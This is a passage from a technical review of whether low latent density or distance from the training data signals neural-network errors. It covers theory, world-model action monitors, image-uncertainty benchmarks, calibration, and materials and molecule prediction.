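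where p_max is the density that z would have if every training point lay exactly there. For example, a density a million times below p_max means that the nearest training point is at most 5.3h away, however many dimensions there are. Suh and colleagues use this relation to put the density into a Lipschitz bound in place of the distance. They still need the Lipschitz constant of the error, which they say is generally difficult to obtain without knowing more about the truth.

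### Far but right, near but wrong

Suppose the true answer is 3z and a linear model has learned exactly that. At a distance of 100 from the nearest training point, the bound with separate constants allows an error of 600, but the actual error is zero. Knuth and colleagues' version also gives zero, because the difference between model and truth never changes. But we can't tell from the training data alone whether the truth remains linear that far out.

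Errors can also be large where the data are dense. Suppose the true output for an input z is z², the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model can only fit a straight line. The best line is flat, at a height of 1. Its error is 1 at z = 0, where the density is highest, and 0 at z = 1 and z = −1, where the density is 39% lower. The error grows again farther out, reaching 8 at z = 3.

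The bound holds here too, because training points near zero also have errors of about 1. Its first term, the error at the nearest training point, accounts for the failure, and the density contains no information about it. Such a model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth, so more data in the dense region would not help.

Distance from the training data implies a larger error on average over many possible true functions. Suppose the true function is drawn at random from a Gaussian process, and the model makes the best possible prediction from the training points. Its expected squared error at z is then the variance of the process at z given those points. With a single noiseless training point and a standard choice of process, this variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.22 at half a unit, 0.63 at one unit and 0.98 at two. Beyond that it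 barely rises, because the training point gives almost no information about the function so far away.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, also point out a worst-case interpretation of the variance. Without noise, its square root is the largest error that interpolation can make on any function within a fixed limit on size and roughness. So the error can grow with distance from the training data on average over possible functions, or in the worst case, without doing so for the actual function.

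Keller and colleagues computed such a variance from the latent representations of SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, in ten simulated household tasks. They changed the starting situations, for example by rephrasing the instruction, moving a camera or blacking out an image. Changes that the scores detected more reliably tended to lower the success rate more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79.

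There were large exceptions, though. Of the changes that one score detected almost perfectly, some reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced the success rate by about 40 points. Mild image noise looked unfamiliar but did no measurable harm.

Among ordinary starting situations of the same task, the best score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of only 0.61. This is partly due to chance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated runs of the same situation. In a separate experiment that included altered starts, the AUROC was 0.79. Distance predicted failure better when the unfamiliar inputs included some that the robot couldn't handle.

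### What covariate-shift theory adds

Under covariate shift, one can estimate the average error on new inputs by weighting known errors by p_t/p_s, the ratio of the new density to the old (see the previous section). The theory also helps explain when a change in density increases the error.

Whether a fall in density increases the error depends largely on whether the model is misspecified. Suppose the inputs in the parabola example move from a bell curve around 0 to one around 2. The flat line's mean squared error rises from 2 to 34. The best line for the new inputs has an error of 2, and one can find it from the old data, given enough of them, by weighting each example by p_t/p_s. If the true relationship were a straight line, the same shift would do no harm and the model would need no weighting, because the line that fits the old inputs would also fit the new ones. The statistician Hidetoshi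 Shimodaira drew this distinction in 2000.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, learn a representation z from labelled data, estimate the density ratio between new and old inputs in that representation, and train a predictor with the resulting weights. Their theory requires z to be *sufficient*, meaning that the original input contains no information about the label beyond what z contains. This is a probabilistic version of the condition behind the nearest-neighbour bound, that the true answer must be a function of z. They also assume that the function is smooth.

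Under these conditions, their upper bound on the excess risk depends on the number of latent dimensions d instead of the number of input dimensions p. If all the functions involved are equally smooth, with smoothness β, the bound shrinks with the number of examples n as

n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p))

With β = 1 and a million examples, these factors are 0.14 for 5 latent dimensions and 0.87 for 100 input dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Density ratios are therefore much easier to estimate in a good representation.

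Their most relevant result for latent density separates shifts that matter for the prediction from shifts that don't. In their model, the label depends on only one coordinate of the input, while the distribution of every coordinate may shift. The shift in coordinate j has a strength τ_j between −1 and 1. They then fit the simplest possible predictor, which gives every input the same probability, and compare it with the best such predictor for the new inputs:

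- Without weights, the predictor stays biased however much data it has, provided the relevant coordinate has shifted.
- With weights from the relevant coordinate alone, the extra risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
- With weights from all the coordinates, it also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but every irrelevant coordinate multiplies it by 1 + τ_j²/3.

Twenty irrelevant coordinates with shifts of strength 0.9 would make the extra risk about 119 times larger. The weights would be correct, but they would vary for reasons unrelated to the labels, so a few examples would dominate the training.

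Irrelevant features similarly weaken latent density as a measure of generalisation. Jiao and colleagues address this by discarding whatever doesn't help to predict the label, whereas the sensitivity constraint of DDU and SNGP favours keeping it. Requiring the representation to be sufficient for predicting the label doesn't resolve this conflict alone, because the raw input is also sufficient and contains every irrelevant detail.

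In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, latent weighting had the highest accuracy of four variants on all six datasets. On the half-moons, it reached 91.1%, compared with 84.8% for the same kind of representation without weights and 81.6% with weights from the original space. But with networks pretrained on ImageNet, it did worse than all ten rival methods, including ordinary training without weights, on three of four collections of office photographs. Jiao and colleagues note that differences between these collections don't by themselves establish covariate shift, so the theory may not apply to them.

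The theory also assumes that the density ratio stays between two fixed positive limits, which excludes inputs far from the training data. If a Gaussian class with unit variance moves up by four units, the ratio is about 3,000 at its new centre and grows without limit above it. The weights also improve training or estimate an average error, but don't identify which individual predictions are wrong.

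### A model that responds too weakly

Some systems measure how far the model's *prediction*, rather than its input, lies from the training data. This distance can fail to indicate the model's error even when the true function is smooth. For example, a *world model* predicts how a scene will develop if a robot takes a certain action, by computing the next latent representation from the current one and the action. A monitor may then reject actions whose predicted result lies too far from the training data.

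Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, prove that this check can fail if the model responds too weakly to the action. Take a familiar action and change it by an amount d. Suppose the true next representation moves by at least a · d, but the predicted one by at most b · d, where b is smaller than a. Let ε₀ be the prediction error for the familiar action. The prediction falls behind the truth, so

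error ≥ (a − b) · d − ε₀

Meanwhile, the monitor's score depends only on the prediction. If the score changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, and the familiar action's score was γ below the rejection threshold, then

score ≤ threshold − γ + K · b · d

The monitor therefore accepts every action for which

(E + ε₀) / (a − b) < d ≤ γ / (K · b)

although its error exceeds E. This is their Proposition 1, and it applies within whatever neighbourhood of the familiar action the assumptions about a and b hold.

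K is 1 for a score that averages the distances to the nearest training points. Suppose the true value changes by at least 2 per unit of action and the prediction changes by at most 0.2, with ε₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

| Change in the action | Error is at least | Score rises by at most | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | accepts |
| 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | accepts |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 | accepts |
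| 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.5 | accepts |

Every change between 0.61 and 2.5 gives an error above 1 without an alarm. If the prediction could move by up to 1.5 per unit instead, the proposition would guarantee acceptance only for changes up to 0.33 and an error above 1 only for changes beyond 2.2. These ranges don't overlap, so the proposition would no longer prove that the monitor fails. The monitor could still fail, since both inequalities are worst-case limits.

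The nearest-neighbour bound is consistent with this result. The action is far from the familiar ones, so a bound based on the distance of the state and action together would allow a large error. The monitor misses the error because it scores only the model's prediction, which leaves out most of the action's effect. If the score also rose directly with the change in the action, by up to 1 per unit, the proposition would guarantee acceptance only up to 0.42, and the certified failures in the example would disappear.

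Yu and colleagues observed the problem in a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle using images from above. They trained the model only on drives without collisions. The training data contained many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because most other steering would have caused a crash. So the model learned that steering has little effect near the obstacle, where it matters most. When they changed the steering in these positions, the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the threshold over the whole range they tested. The members of an ensemble sometimes even disagreed less, which they attribute to a bias the members share.

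To remedy this, Yu and colleagues add a penalty during training when the prediction responds too little to the action in well-covered regions. In tests where a monitor corrected a randomly steering vehicle, the penalty raised the share of safe drives from 60% to 80% with the nearest-neighbour score, from 91% to 96% with a flow-based score, and from 38% to 44% with an ensemble. Unlike spectral normalisation, this penalty targets a difference that the designers know to be important. But it only requires the response to be large enough, so the response may still be in the wrong direction, and Yu and colleagues say that the penalty doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

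### Predictions that return to familiar regions

When a world model predicts many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, small errors can also build up. If the true dynamics can increase an existing error by 10% per step and the model adds an error of 0.01 at each step, the total can reach 11.6 after 50 steps. A measure of uncertainty about the next step could stay low throughout, because each step is accurate given the one before. To be useful over long predictions, the measure should at least rise as the predictions move away from the true trajectory.

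In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that it may do the opposite. They studied the recurrent state space model, the type of world model behind Dreamer, a family of agents that learn to act largely from imagined experience. They trained it five times per task on images from four simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement between five networks that predict the next latent state. This disagreement is usually low where training data are plentiful, and they used it to identify well-supported regions, although it isn't a density.

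From each run they chose ten familiar starting states, with low uncertainty, and ten unfamiliar ones, with high uncertainty, and had the model predict 50 steps from each. They then ran the same actions in a simulator and compared the predicted positions of the body with the actual ones. The error grew from both kinds of start, but the uncertainty didn't grow with it. From familiar starts it stayed low, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level.

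Their explanation is that the learned dynamics pull the imagined sequence back towards regions well covered by the training data, whatever happens in the real system. The model then makes confident predictions about a familiar situation that the body isn't in. In their comparison, a model that worked directly with the body's physical state made unstable predictions from unfamiliar starts and its uncertainty stayed high, so the error was at least visible.

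The model also systematically overestimated rewards in these imagined sequences. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions tend to be those where the agent was performing well. An agent that learns from such sequences could therefore become overconfident in behaviour that doesn't work.

The growing error is better established than its explanation. The researchers had to train an extra decoder to read positions from the latent states, and its accuracy was limited. But the decoder can't account for the growth, because predictions regularly updated with real images stayed accurate from familiar starts with the same decoder. The evidence for the pull towards familiar regions comes mainly from two-dimensional maps of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe the pull as an observation rather than a definitive finding. They suspect the cause is how these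 models learn their latent space. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone wouldn't fix the problem.

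## Whether density separates right from wrong predictions in image models

Distance from the training data implies a larger error only under assumptions that the training data can't confirm. Researchers can still test the link directly by checking whether labelled images that a network gets wrong have lower densities than those it gets right. This tests the second reading from the first section, that predictions are more often wrong for individual inputs with lower density.

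Postels, the first author of the paper that made the original claim, later led such a test. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (ICML 2022) compared methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single pass through one network. It found that scores based on latent density were poor guides to whether a prediction is right.

### How the test works

The right answer in an out-of-distribution test doesn't depend on the model, so Postels and colleagues instead measured how well each method separates a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

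The researchers trained 50-layer residual networks (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They tested the networks on CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, which contain the test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. They repeated the training five times for each method and averaged the results.

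Four of the methods use latent density: DDU, MIR, DCU and PostNet. MIR is the current name for Postels's own method with the reconstruction loss. DCU trains the network to tell individual images apart as well as to classify them, and PostNet trains a normalising flow for each class together with the classifier.

Postels and colleagues call the property they measure calibration, which usually means that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A density isn't a probability of being right, so they require only that predictions with higher uncertainty be more likely to be wrong. They measure this with the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions and with a new metric, the *relative area under the lift curve* (rAULC).

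To compute the rAULC, one sorts the predictions from most to least certain. Let F(q) be the accuracy among the most certain fraction q, and F_R(q) the accuracy one would expect if the order were random. With steps of size s,

AULC = −1 + Σ_i s · F(q_i) / F_R(q_i)

Dividing this by the AULC of a perfect ordering gives the rAULC. It is 1 if every right prediction comes before every wrong one, about 0 for a random order, and negative if the errors tend to be among the most certain predictions. The division is meant to stop the metric from favouring more accurate models.

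Suppose a network makes four predictions and gets one wrong. The table shows how the two metrics depend on the error's position in the order.

| Place of the error | Accuracy of the 1, 2, 3 and 4 most certain | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 100%, 100%, 67%, 75% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Second | 100%, 50%, 67%, 75% | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| Most certain | 0%, 50%, 67%, 75% | 0 | −1.44 |

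As a wrong prediction moves up the certainty ranking, the AUROC drops by the same amount with each step, while the rAULC drops faster near the top. The rAULC therefore penalises confident errors more, which suits applications where people act only on the most certain predictions.

### Results on damaged photographs

The last column of the table shows how well the same methods, trained on CIFAR-10, detected CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar.

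| Method | Errors on CIFAR10-C, AUROC | Errors on CIFAR10-C, rAULC | Errors on CIFAR100-C, AUROC | Unfamiliar images, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.861 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.638 |
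| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.921 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | – |

All the density methods ranked errors better than chance, so density contains some information about them. On CIFAR10-C, three of the four did about as well as softmax entropy, which requires no extra computation. On CIFAR100-C, all four had a lower AUROC than softmax entropy. Dropout and ensembles did clearly better than any density method on both datasets. DUQ didn't converge on CIFAR-100.

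DCU shows the difference between the two tasks most clearly. It detected unfamiliar images far better than the ensemble (AUROC 0.921 against 0.758), but the ensemble ranked errors better.

Even the modest scores for errors may overstate how much density reveals about single images. For each kind of damage, Postels and colleagues pooled images of every severity with undamaged ones. Networks make more errors on damaged images, so a score that only detected damage would still separate errors from correct predictions better than chance.

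We can estimate the size of this effect from Guérin and colleagues' results on brightened images. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at the first level of brightening and 37.9% at the third. Suppose a score separates brightened from original images perfectly but orders the images within each group at random. If half the images are originals, its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.65 when the rest are brightened to the first level and 0.81 when they are brightened to the third. An AUROC of 0.79 on pooled data therefore doesn't by itself show that density can pick out the misclassified images among equally damaged ones. The same caution applies to the other methods. When Postels and colleagues plotted the severity levels separately, the density methods still did worse than the alternatives.

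### Street scenes and a driving simulator

The second part of the study used networks that label every pixel of a street scene. One test applied the same 15 kinds of damage to Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken from cars in real cities. The other used CARLA, a driving simulator in which the researchers could change the conditions gradually. They trained the networks on midday scenes, then lowered the sun in small steps to below the horizon and, separately, increased the rain. They called the resulting dataset CARLA-C.

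| Method | Cityscapes-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

On CARLA-C, DDU did worse than guessing, giving a wrongly labelled pixel a higher density than a correctly labelled one in about 53% of random pairs. Its network labelled ordinary scenes about as well as the other networks did, so this wasn't simply the result of a bad classifier. MIR did much better than DDU but still much worse than softmax entropy.

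Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but in their results softmax entropy was marginally ahead of SNGP on CARLA-C by both metrics. In their most realistic test, no single-pass method improved on the entropy of an ordinary network.

The alternatives do better in the example images. With the sun at its lowest, all the networks shown labelled the entire sky as a building. The ordinary network was the most confident in this mistake, since its softmax entropy was high mainly along the edges of objects. MIR, SNGP and dropout gave the wrongly labelled areas higher uncertainty. Density may therefore be more useful for detecting when a network fails over a whole region than for ranking pixels across all conditions, though a few examples can't establish this.

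### Why density ranked errors poorly

Postels and colleagues agree that an input's location in latent space contains information about whether the prediction is right. But the features also contain other information, so density is an ambiguous guide to errors. They point out that SNGP, the best of the single-pass methods, derives its uncertainty from its predictions. They therefore advise against relying only on latent distances or densities when uncertainty has to reflect a model's performance.

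This explanation fits the earlier examples in which an input was unusual only in directions that didn't affect the class scores. It is also a considerable change from the 2020 paper's conclusion.

An appendix gives a second explanation. Latent density is computed from a single network with fixed weights, although many other sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well. Because density doesn't account for these alternatives, it may underestimate the uncertainty about a prediction. This could help explain why ensembles and dropout did better, but not why softmax entropy did better than DDU, since softmax entropy also comes from one network with fixed weights.

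### A different test with the same damaged images

Mukhoti and colleagues had also tested DDU on CIFAR10-C, and their results look much better. They plotted AUROC against the severity of the damage for four network designs. DDU did better than the other single-pass methods and often about as well as an ensemble.

But they treated the original images as familiar and the damaged ones as unfamiliar, and measured how well density separated the two groups. Their curves show how well density detects damage, not misclassification. If a network correctly classifies a slightly foggy photograph, a low density counts as a success in this test but as a failure in the test by Postels and colleagues. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

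There is a more serious problem with the comparison. The version of DDU that Postels and colleagues built was also poor at detecting unfamiliar images, the task for which its inventors designed it. Both groups trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, but their AUROCs were far apart:

| Unfamiliar images | DDU as tested by Mukhoti and colleagues | DDU as tested by Postels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
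| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.663 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.900 | 0.638 |

Differences in the networks may explain part of this gap. Mukhoti and colleagues changed the standard residual network to make it more sensitive to its input. Where the network shrinks an image, the standard shortcut connection keeps one value from each block of four, whereas theirs averages all four. Postels and colleagues gave every method the same underlying network and chose the strength of each method's constraint by how well the network classified validation images, not by the quality of its uncertainty estimates. For DDU on CIFAR-10, this gave a loose spectral-normalisation limit of 7.

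DDU's scores of 0.673 and 0.467 are therefore weak evidence of how well DDU can perform, but the broader finding doesn't depend on them. MIR, the researchers' own method, detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.916, and DCU detected unfamiliar images even better, but neither ranked errors better than softmax entropy overall.

DDU's inventors could also object that the comparison by Postels and colleagues doesn't include DDU's combination of density and softmax entropy.

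### Whether stronger regularisation helps

Another defence is that density works if training preserves enough information about the input. Postels and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They trained small networks, varying the strength of each method's constraint, and measured how that strength correlated with the rAULC.

| Method | What the constraint does | Spearman correlation with rAULC |
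|---|---|---|
| MIR | Makes the input recoverable from the features | 0.96 |
| SNGP | Limits how far each layer can stretch a vector | 0.61 |
| DDU | Limits how far each layer can stretch a vector | −0.43 |
| DUQ | Penalises gradients that are too large or too small | −0.83 |

The result for MIR supports the defence, but a correlation shows only the direction of the effect, and on the harder datasets MIR was no better overall than softmax entropy. Rotation is also a favourable case, because the angle determines both how unfamiliar the digits look and how often the network misreads them.

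Strengthening the same constraint went with opposite trends in DDU and SNGP, though the correlation for DDU was weak. The paper doesn't make clear which method tended to benefit. In both methods a *smaller* parameter means a stronger constraint, and the reported correlations could use either the parameter itself or a reversed sign. If they use the parameter itself, a stronger constraint tended to help DDU and harm SNGP, and if the sign was reversed, the effects were the other way round.

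Postels and colleagues suggest that these constraints fail because they preserve distances between pixel values, which mean little for images. Their experiment can't really establish this for DDU, because spectral normalisation relies on residual connections to keep different inputs apart, and they describe the network in this test as a plain one with three hidden layers. The constraint didn't help reliably in that network, but it might still help in the residual networks for which DDU was designed.

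### Evidence in favour of density on ordinary images

One test from DDU's inventors did measure correctness, with a more favourable result. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, used a network that labels the pixels of everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. They set a threshold above which a pixel counts as uncertain, and measured three things:

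- how often the network is right when it is certain
- how often it is uncertain when it is wrong
- the share of all pixels that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain

At most thresholds, density scored higher on all three measures than softmax entropy, dropout or an ensemble of three networks. It took about 0.26 seconds per image, compared with 0.88 for the ensemble. In one photograph, the network mislabelled a large patch. Density was low throughout the patch, while softmax entropy was high only at its edges.

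This contradicts the street-scene experiment in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, where softmax entropy had a much higher AUROC for errors than density. Both studies used the same type of segmentation network on ordinary images. The datasets and density estimates differ, but the difference in measures may matter more. The same threshold can mark very different shares of the pixels as uncertain under different scores, so comparing scores threshold by threshold can favour one for reasons unrelated to how well it ranks errors. An AUROC avoids this problem, but Mukhoti and colleagues show only curves. Their result is a reason not to dismiss density on ordinary images, though the other study's AUROCs are better evidence about ranking.

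### ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) later tested the same question on a much larger dataset, ImageNet, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They built 19 uncertainty methods on pretrained ResNet-50 networks and compared 18 of them, leaving out DUQ because it was unstable. They separately tested how well the methods detected damaged images and wrong predictions.

In the first test, half the images were ordinary and half were damaged at the second of five severity levels, which reduced the network's accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis distance detected the damaged images best, but it had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it on damage of this severity. It no longer led at the third level. DDU, like the Mahalanobis distance, relies on Gaussians fitted to latent representations, but it came last in the first test, with an AUROC of 0.675.

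Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that fitting a method to its task matters more than the intuition behind the method. DDU may also have done worse because ImageNet has few images per class and DDU needs a separate covariance matrix for each class, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses a shared one.

The ranking changed completely in the second test, which used ordinary ImageNet images. The Mahalanobis distance, which had been best at recognising damage, was almost no help in separating right from wrong predictions. Most of the other methods had AUROCs within 0.014 of the AUROC for an ordinary network's own uncertainty.

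This stark example comes from a specialised detector, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that also alters each input slightly to increase the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images. A plain latent density might retain more information about errors. Results for the Mahalanobis distance also vary between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found a false positive rate of 58.2% with one vision model and 31.3% with a similar one on the same unfamiliar images. The paper attributes much of this variation to differences in the length of the latent vectors. Rescaling the vectors improves the detection of unfamiliar images, but the experiments don't show whether it also helps to find errors.

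Mucsányi and colleagues also increased the damage step by step and measured how well each method recognised wrong predictions. At the highest level, the network's accuracy was below 25%, but the AUROC for errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis distance. This weakens a common argument for density, that a model's own confidence stops being informative on unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, however, error recognition deteriorated along with accuracy. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's wide variety of training images may account for the difference.

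They also warn against drawing conclusions about large datasets from small ones. On nine of their 13 tasks, the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. The CIFAR results of Postels and colleagues may therefore not apply to larger models. Both benchmarks use ResNets, a design from the mid-2010s, so neither directly tests the image models people use now.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still place the density methods DDU and DUQ in the top tier, but for detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong predictions.

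### Whether density adds to confidence

A score that ranks errors badly on its own could still improve a model's confidence, as in Ramalho and Miranda's experiment. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing the Mahalanobis distance with softmax entropy, because the two had a rank correlation of only 0.15 and so seem to measure different things. A low correlation is necessary for the distance to add much, but it isn't enough, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the entropy. The distance probably adds little on ordinary images, where it couldn't identify errors, but it could help on a mixture of ordinary and damaged images.

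Combining features with the model's outputs doesn't reliably help detect unfamiliar images either. Li and colleagues tested ViM, a score that uses both, and found that with vision transformers it was hardly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance and sometimes worse.

More recent studies use density to correct a classifier's confidence. They build on *temperature scaling*, which divides the classifier's scores by a number T before the softmax. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2. Ordinary temperature scaling uses the same T for every image. *Density-aware calibration* (DAC) sets T for each image based on its distance from its nearest training neighbours at several layers.

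A separate T for each image can change which predictions look most reliable. Suppose a familiar image has scores of 3 and 0 and an unfamiliar one has scores of 4 and 0. With T = 1 for both, the network is more confident about the unfamiliar image. If T is raised to 2 for the unfamiliar image only, the network's confidence about that image falls to 88%, below the 95% for the familiar image.

DAC had given good results on artificially damaged images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested it on changes that occur in practice, such as new hospital scanners and different ways of staining tissue. They added DAC to several existing correction methods and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

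DAC reduced the gap substantially for mammograms from other scanners, but it made two of the correction methods worse for tissue slides with different staining. It had little effect on chest X-rays and on two photo collections whose test images showed new subtypes of the familiar classes.

A simpler change helped more consistently. Roschewitz and colleagues chose a single T using ordinary images plus about a tenth as many photographs of textures, which were unrelated to any of the tasks. This improved calibration on the changed images in all eight tasks, although it sometimes worsened it on familiar images. The method required examples of unfamiliar images, but no measure of how far each test image lay from the training data.

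These results concern average confidence, so they don't directly show whether density helps to identify individual errors. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every image has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but its confidence is the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, report a more consistent benefit in systems that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. Such a system represents each possible object by a vector of 256 numbers. They fitted a normalising flow per class to these vectors and used the resulting density to adjust the temperature:

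T(z) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · d(z)))

Here d(z) measures how far the log density of a candidate object is above or below average, the system learns s from data, and γ limits the adjustment. With γ = 0.5, the temperature stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual value. The system also uses the density to correct the estimated uncertainty about each object's position and size. This worked better than standard corrections with both cameras and laser scanners, on ordinary data and under changed conditions such as heavy rain or snow.

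Unlike the other densities, this one covers only candidates that matched a real object in the training data, because Beemelmanns and colleagues left out the system's false detections when fitting it. A low density therefore means that a candidate differs from the system's past correct detections, which is more relevant to errors than its distance from the training data as a whole. Their comparison with standard corrections doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fitting the density this way.

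## Where low density has gone with larger errors: materials, molecules and tables

Latent density did little to identify a network's errors on photographs and street scenes. It has done better in chemistry and materials science, where networks predict numbers such as the energy of a crystal or the force on an atom. Chemists use these networks to avoid slow quantum-mechanical calculations, and they want to know which predictions to check. They can run the slow calculation on a test case to get a reference answer, then compare the density with the size of the network's error.

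### Crystals with an element left out

The broadest evidence comes from Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They predicted formation energy, the energy a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements, for crystals in three databases of 76,000 to about a million entries each. In each of more than 700 tasks, they removed one kind of crystal from the training data and tested the model on that kind. One task might remove every crystal that contained magnesium, another every crystal with an element from a certain row of the periodic table, and another every crystal with a certain symmetry.

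They measured accuracy by R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true energy, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average true energy of the test crystals. A perfect model scores 1, and a score of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting ȳ.

Most of the tasks were easy. On one database, a network called ALIGNN, which represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks that removed a single element, even though its training data had no examples of that element bonding with others. The worst results were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

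To explain the difference, Li, Rubungo and colleagues looked at where the test crystals fell in the latent space. They projected the latent representations onto a plane with UMAP, a method that aims to keep neighbouring points together, and computed a kernel density estimate of the training data on that plane. They counted a test crystal as inside the training region if the density at its position exceeded 0.001.

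| Removed from training | Test crystals inside the training region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | R² much lower outside the region than inside |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside, much worse outside |
| Crystals of five or more elements | 92% | Average error lower than on familiar kinds of crystal |

Of the results so far, these come closest to what Postels and colleagues predicted. Magnesium and oxygen compounds were both missing from the training data, so a detector that flagged unseen elements would have rejected both. Density instead separated the crystals the network predicted well from those it predicted poorly, even among compounds of the same missing element.

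The training region also predicted whether more data would help. For crystals of five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds, enlarging the training set from 100 to 100,000 crystals made already bad predictions worse. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million training crystals increased the average error fivefold, while the error on familiar crystals kept falling. The network trained on the small set made errors centred around zero, but training on the full set led it to overestimate the energy in most cases. A model can therefore get worse outside the training region while improving on familiar data, so knowing that a crystal lies outside the region doesn't indicate how large the error will be.

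The evidence is weaker for individual crystals. Li, Rubungo and colleagues plotted each crystal's error against density for one task, which removed all elements in the fifth row of the periodic table. The average error tended to fall as density rose, but they acknowledge that density didn't track individual errors perfectly. The plot also used hand-designed descriptions of the crystals, the inputs to a model made of decision trees, so it's only indirect evidence about *latent* density.

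The percentages in the table depend on the researchers' choice of UMAP and of a density threshold. UMAP adjusts distances to the local spacing of the points, which tends to even out density, so density on the map can differ considerably from density in the original space. The threshold of 0.001 is meaningful only on the scale of that map. A contrast as large as the one for oxygen would probably remain under another reasonable threshold, but the share of crystals on each side would change.

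R² can also exaggerate a difference between groups, because it depends on how much the true energies vary within each group. An average squared error of 0.02 gives an R² of 0.98 if the variance of the energies is 1, but only 0.5 if the variance is 0.04. Predictions with a low R² can still be useful. In one of the databases, ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies but were systematically too high. A simple linear correction could remove much of such an error, but density doesn't show whether an error can be corrected this way.

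Further analysis suggested that the models failed on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly because chemical composition relates to energy differently for these elements. Low density went with larger errors here because the crystals where this relation differed also had unfamiliar features.

### Latent distance as an error bar for molecules

Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) had tested a similar idea earlier on individual molecules. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, they measured the distance from a new molecule to its nearest training examples in a neural network's last hidden layer. The network predicted an energy difference between two electronic states of metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom). They trained it on 1,901 computer-generated complexes and tested it on 116 real ones chosen to differ from these. The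 average error was 1.5 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole) on the training data and 8.6 on the test complexes.

About a fifth of the test complexes had errors no larger than the training average, while a tenth had errors above 20 kcal/mol. Janet and colleagues reduced the average error to 3 kcal/mol by keeping only the complexes closest to the training data in latent space, about a quarter of the total. When they selected complexes by distance between inputs instead, the average error stayed at 5 kcal/mol or above.

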